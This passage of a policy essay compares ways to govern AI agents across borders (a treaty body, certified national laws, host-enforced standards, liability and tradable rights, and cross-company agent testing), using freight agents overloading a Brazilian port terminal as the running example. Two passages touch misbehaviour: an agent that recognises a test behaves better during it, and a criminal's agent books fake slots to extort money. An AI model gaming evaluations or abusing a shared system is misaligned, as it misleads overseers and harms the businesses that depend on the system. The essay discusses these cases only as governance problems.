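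These are good reasons not to have the ITU approve agents or write their technical rules. They are weaker objections to giving it the smaller role of keeping a directory of government contact points, forwarding complaints and lending engineers to countries that have too few. This work changes slowly, needs almost every state to take part and resembles what the Bureau already does. Other bodies could handle the rest. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* favours spreading AI governance across several centres, so that a failure at one does not stop the others. The Bureau's 14-month delay in processing satellite filings supports that argument.

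### Certifying whole countries

A German regulator can order a German firm to stop its agent the same day, but it has no authority over a firm in Singapore. Trager and colleagues propose to connect national laws by certifying countries, instead of companies or AI projects. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A group of states sets up an International AI Organization and agrees on minimum standards.
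2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to export inputs such as advanced chips.
4. In a stricter version, a country must write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate.

Under the stricter version, the trade bans would apply automatically, and states would have to agree to lift them. This addresses a common weakness of treaties, that each state would rather leave the burden of punishing a violator to others.

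Kenya has been through a similar process in aviation. The American aviation regulator rates countries on how well they supervise their airlines, and Kenya got the top rating in February 2017. Kenya Airways could then open a direct route to New York, which it did in October 2018.

The 2023 proposal mainly concerns licences for powerful models, the firms that train them and large data centres, so states would have to add standards for agents' conduct. The German firm would then follow German rules on records, identification and emergency stops, and Brazil would accept this as enough. The firm could comply once instead of separately in every country where its agent works.

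Software is harder to stop at a border than a shipping container, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. Host systems could help by asking for a digital signature that links each agent to a certified country. The stricter version could also fall apart if a few large markets left. However, Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with a few major players, whose markets would give others a reason to join.

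Trager and colleagues expect developing countries to take part at low cost, especially if the organisation monitors companies for them. But failing the assessment could be expensive. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and is one of the models for the proposal, put Kenya on its "grey list" in February 2024. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that such a listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. If Kenya failed a similar assessment for agents, its freight firm could lose access to foreign ports because of the government's shortcomings. It would be fairer to let such a firm qualify on its own, for example by paying a deposit and accepting a low request limit.

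### Standards that host systems enforce

The terminal can refuse a request in milliseconds without a treaty. A host's rules can have worldwide reach if the host is important enough. In February 2024, Google began requiring anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate them and keep spam complaints low. Bulk senders everywhere had to comply to reach Gmail users, and Google later reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024.

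*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes protocols that could partly build on existing login systems. Host standards would require the German firm to sign its agent's requests and keep to the terminal's limit and waiting times.

Deployers might also have to specify where an agent may act. Signé and Yee Amezaga discuss oversight of agents in *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, an article for the think tank Brookings. Internet Law Review's Chinese commentary on the article argues for writing jurisdictions into an agent's permissions. An agent permitted to work in Brazil would then have to ask before booking slots in Argentina. The commentary also notes that very detailed permissions use up the time an agent is supposed to save, while broad ones leave room for unexpected actions.

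The main worry is that hosts have interests of their own. The terminal may tolerate ten accounts because they bring in business, and a marketplace with its own shopping agent may want to keep competitors' agents out. In November 2025 Amazon, which has its own AI shopping tools, sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself. A host can reasonably require that, but an outsider would find it hard to tell how much the wish to exclude a rival influenced Amazon's decision to sue.

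National law could limit this abuse by making hosts publish their rules and apply them to their own agents. The terminal is in Brazil, so Brazil could order it to set a fair limit without any other government's agreement. Volunteers who run a small host, such as a wiki, may never set up signature checks, so the checks would have to be on by default in their software.

### Lawsuits and tradable rights

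Courts could make deployers pay for the damage their agents cause, without a regulator having to predict it. The German firm knows its own agent better than any government does, and an insurer could charge the firm higher premiums if it kept poor records.

Liability deters a firm only if victims recover their losses often enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose the Singaporean firm earns an extra €4,000 by exceeding its limit, while the other firms lose €10,000. If victims recover their losses in 30% of such cases, the firm pays €3,000 on average and still profits. Victims would have to recover their losses more than 40% of the time to remove that profit. If the €10,000 loss is spread across fifty firms at €200 each, probably none will sue.

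The law on agents is also unsettled. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* raises the questions of whether an agent's actions bind its user under contract law and how courts should divide liability among users, developers and intermediaries. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps, especially for model developers. At the port, each of three identical firms can look responsible for nearly all of the delay. Courts could avoid having to divide responsibility this way by holding liable only the firms that exceeded their limits, but someone would have to set those limits first.

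A Kenyan judgment may be hard to enforce in Singapore, so the terminal could require every customer to agree to arbitration in its terms of use. More than 170 states, including Brazil, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. Similarly, anyone who registers a .com address accepts a procedure in which trademark owners can challenge the registration, wherever either side lives. A simple case takes about two months, which is too slow for a holiday rush, but it costs from $1,500, much less than a foreign lawsuit.

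Tradable rights would let firms settle some conflicts before damage occurs. Followers of Coase worked out in detail how to turn radio spectrum into property. In 1969 the economist Arthur De Vany and colleagues proposed defining each right by the time, area and frequencies it covers, and limiting the signal's strength outside them. Owners could divide, combine and sell these rights. Guatemala adopted a fairly similar system in 1996.

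The port's equivalent would be a right to send, say, 30 requests a second to the terminal during certain hours. The terminal could create such rights by contract and cancel them if the holder cheated. But a spectrum owner in Guatemala still depends on the ITU treaty for protection from transmitters across the border. Similarly, a right at the terminal would not protect the Kenyan firm from an attacker who never signed the contract.

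### Testing agents from different companies together

Each of these arrangements would work better if people knew how agents from different companies behave together. SIPRI's 2025 essay found no framework that required or even enabled developers to test this. It proposed secure, neutral environments where models from different providers could interact, and named the ITU, the network of national AI safety institutes and the industry's Frontier Model Forum as possible coordinators. It also called for a "social contract" of behavioural norms between agents.

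More than a year later, the idea was still a proposal. A memo that followed a 2026 workshop with Brookings calls for tests of conflict, collusion and hostile influence between agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists the memo's other recommendations, which include standard agent IDs, automatic containment and incident reports. The memo also recommends using insurance, liability and government purchasing to reward good behaviour. The Paris Call promises a common framework for evaluating powerful models, but it does not mention tests of how different companies' agents interact.

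Such tests would quickly become numerous, since ten models form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Each time one developer released a new version, the testers would have to repeat the tests for nine pairs and 36 groups. They would have to concentrate on common combinations and on situations such as a crowded port. Shared standards could reduce the work. The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* presents collaborative and security tests as a way to lower costs. Agents that recognise a test could behave better during it than at the port, so hosts would still need their limits.

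### An accidental overload and a hostile agent

No published work seems to compare the four options for agents, so the ratings below are judgements based on the precedents above.

| | Speed | Reach over unwilling states | Cost to small countries | Power to stop an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Years to set up, then days or weeks per complaint | Weak, since a state can stay out or ignore findings | Low | Only through the sponsoring state |
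| Certified national laws | Years to set up, then hours or days per order | Fairly strong if the state needs certified markets | High for a country that fails | Strong over deployers and data centres at home |
| Host standards | Months to agree, then milliseconds per request | Covers any agent that uses the host | Low for governments, but large foreign hosts may set the terms | Immediate, but only at that host |
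| Liability and tradable rights | Seconds per trade, months or years per claim | Weak unless the deployer has assets within reach | Low for governments, high for small claimants | Rarely in time |

Host standards are the best option when the three freight agents overload the terminal by accident. The terminal refuses the excess requests and the agents slow down, without any government needing to know. If the terminal doesn't act, Brazil can order it to. A treaty body would probably not reach a decision until after the holiday, but it could help later if the same agents caused trouble at ports in several countries.

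A hostile agent is much harder to deal with. Suppose a criminal runs a freely downloadable model on rented computers in four countries. The agent registers forty fake freight firms, books 500 slots a day that no truck will use, and demands money to stop. The terminal could take a €50 deposit for each slot and keep it if no truck arrives, which would cost the criminal €25,000 a day. The terminal could also block the forty accounts, but the agent could open more or move to another port.

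To end the attack, police need powers under national law to find the criminal or shut down the computers. Trager and colleagues propose requiring large data centres to report high-risk uses, but their example threshold is 1,000 specialised chips, far more than a booking agent needs. Ordinary police cooperation would probably help more. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime already requires its members, including Brazil and Germany, to maintain a 24-hour contact point. The Kenyan firm could sue for its losses only if somebody identified the criminal. There would also be no sponsoring state to bring a treaty complaint against, because none had agreed to answer for the agent.

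If a government runs the hostile agent itself, none of the four can force it to stop. The terminal can keep refusing the agent's requests, and Brazil can try diplomacy or sanctions.
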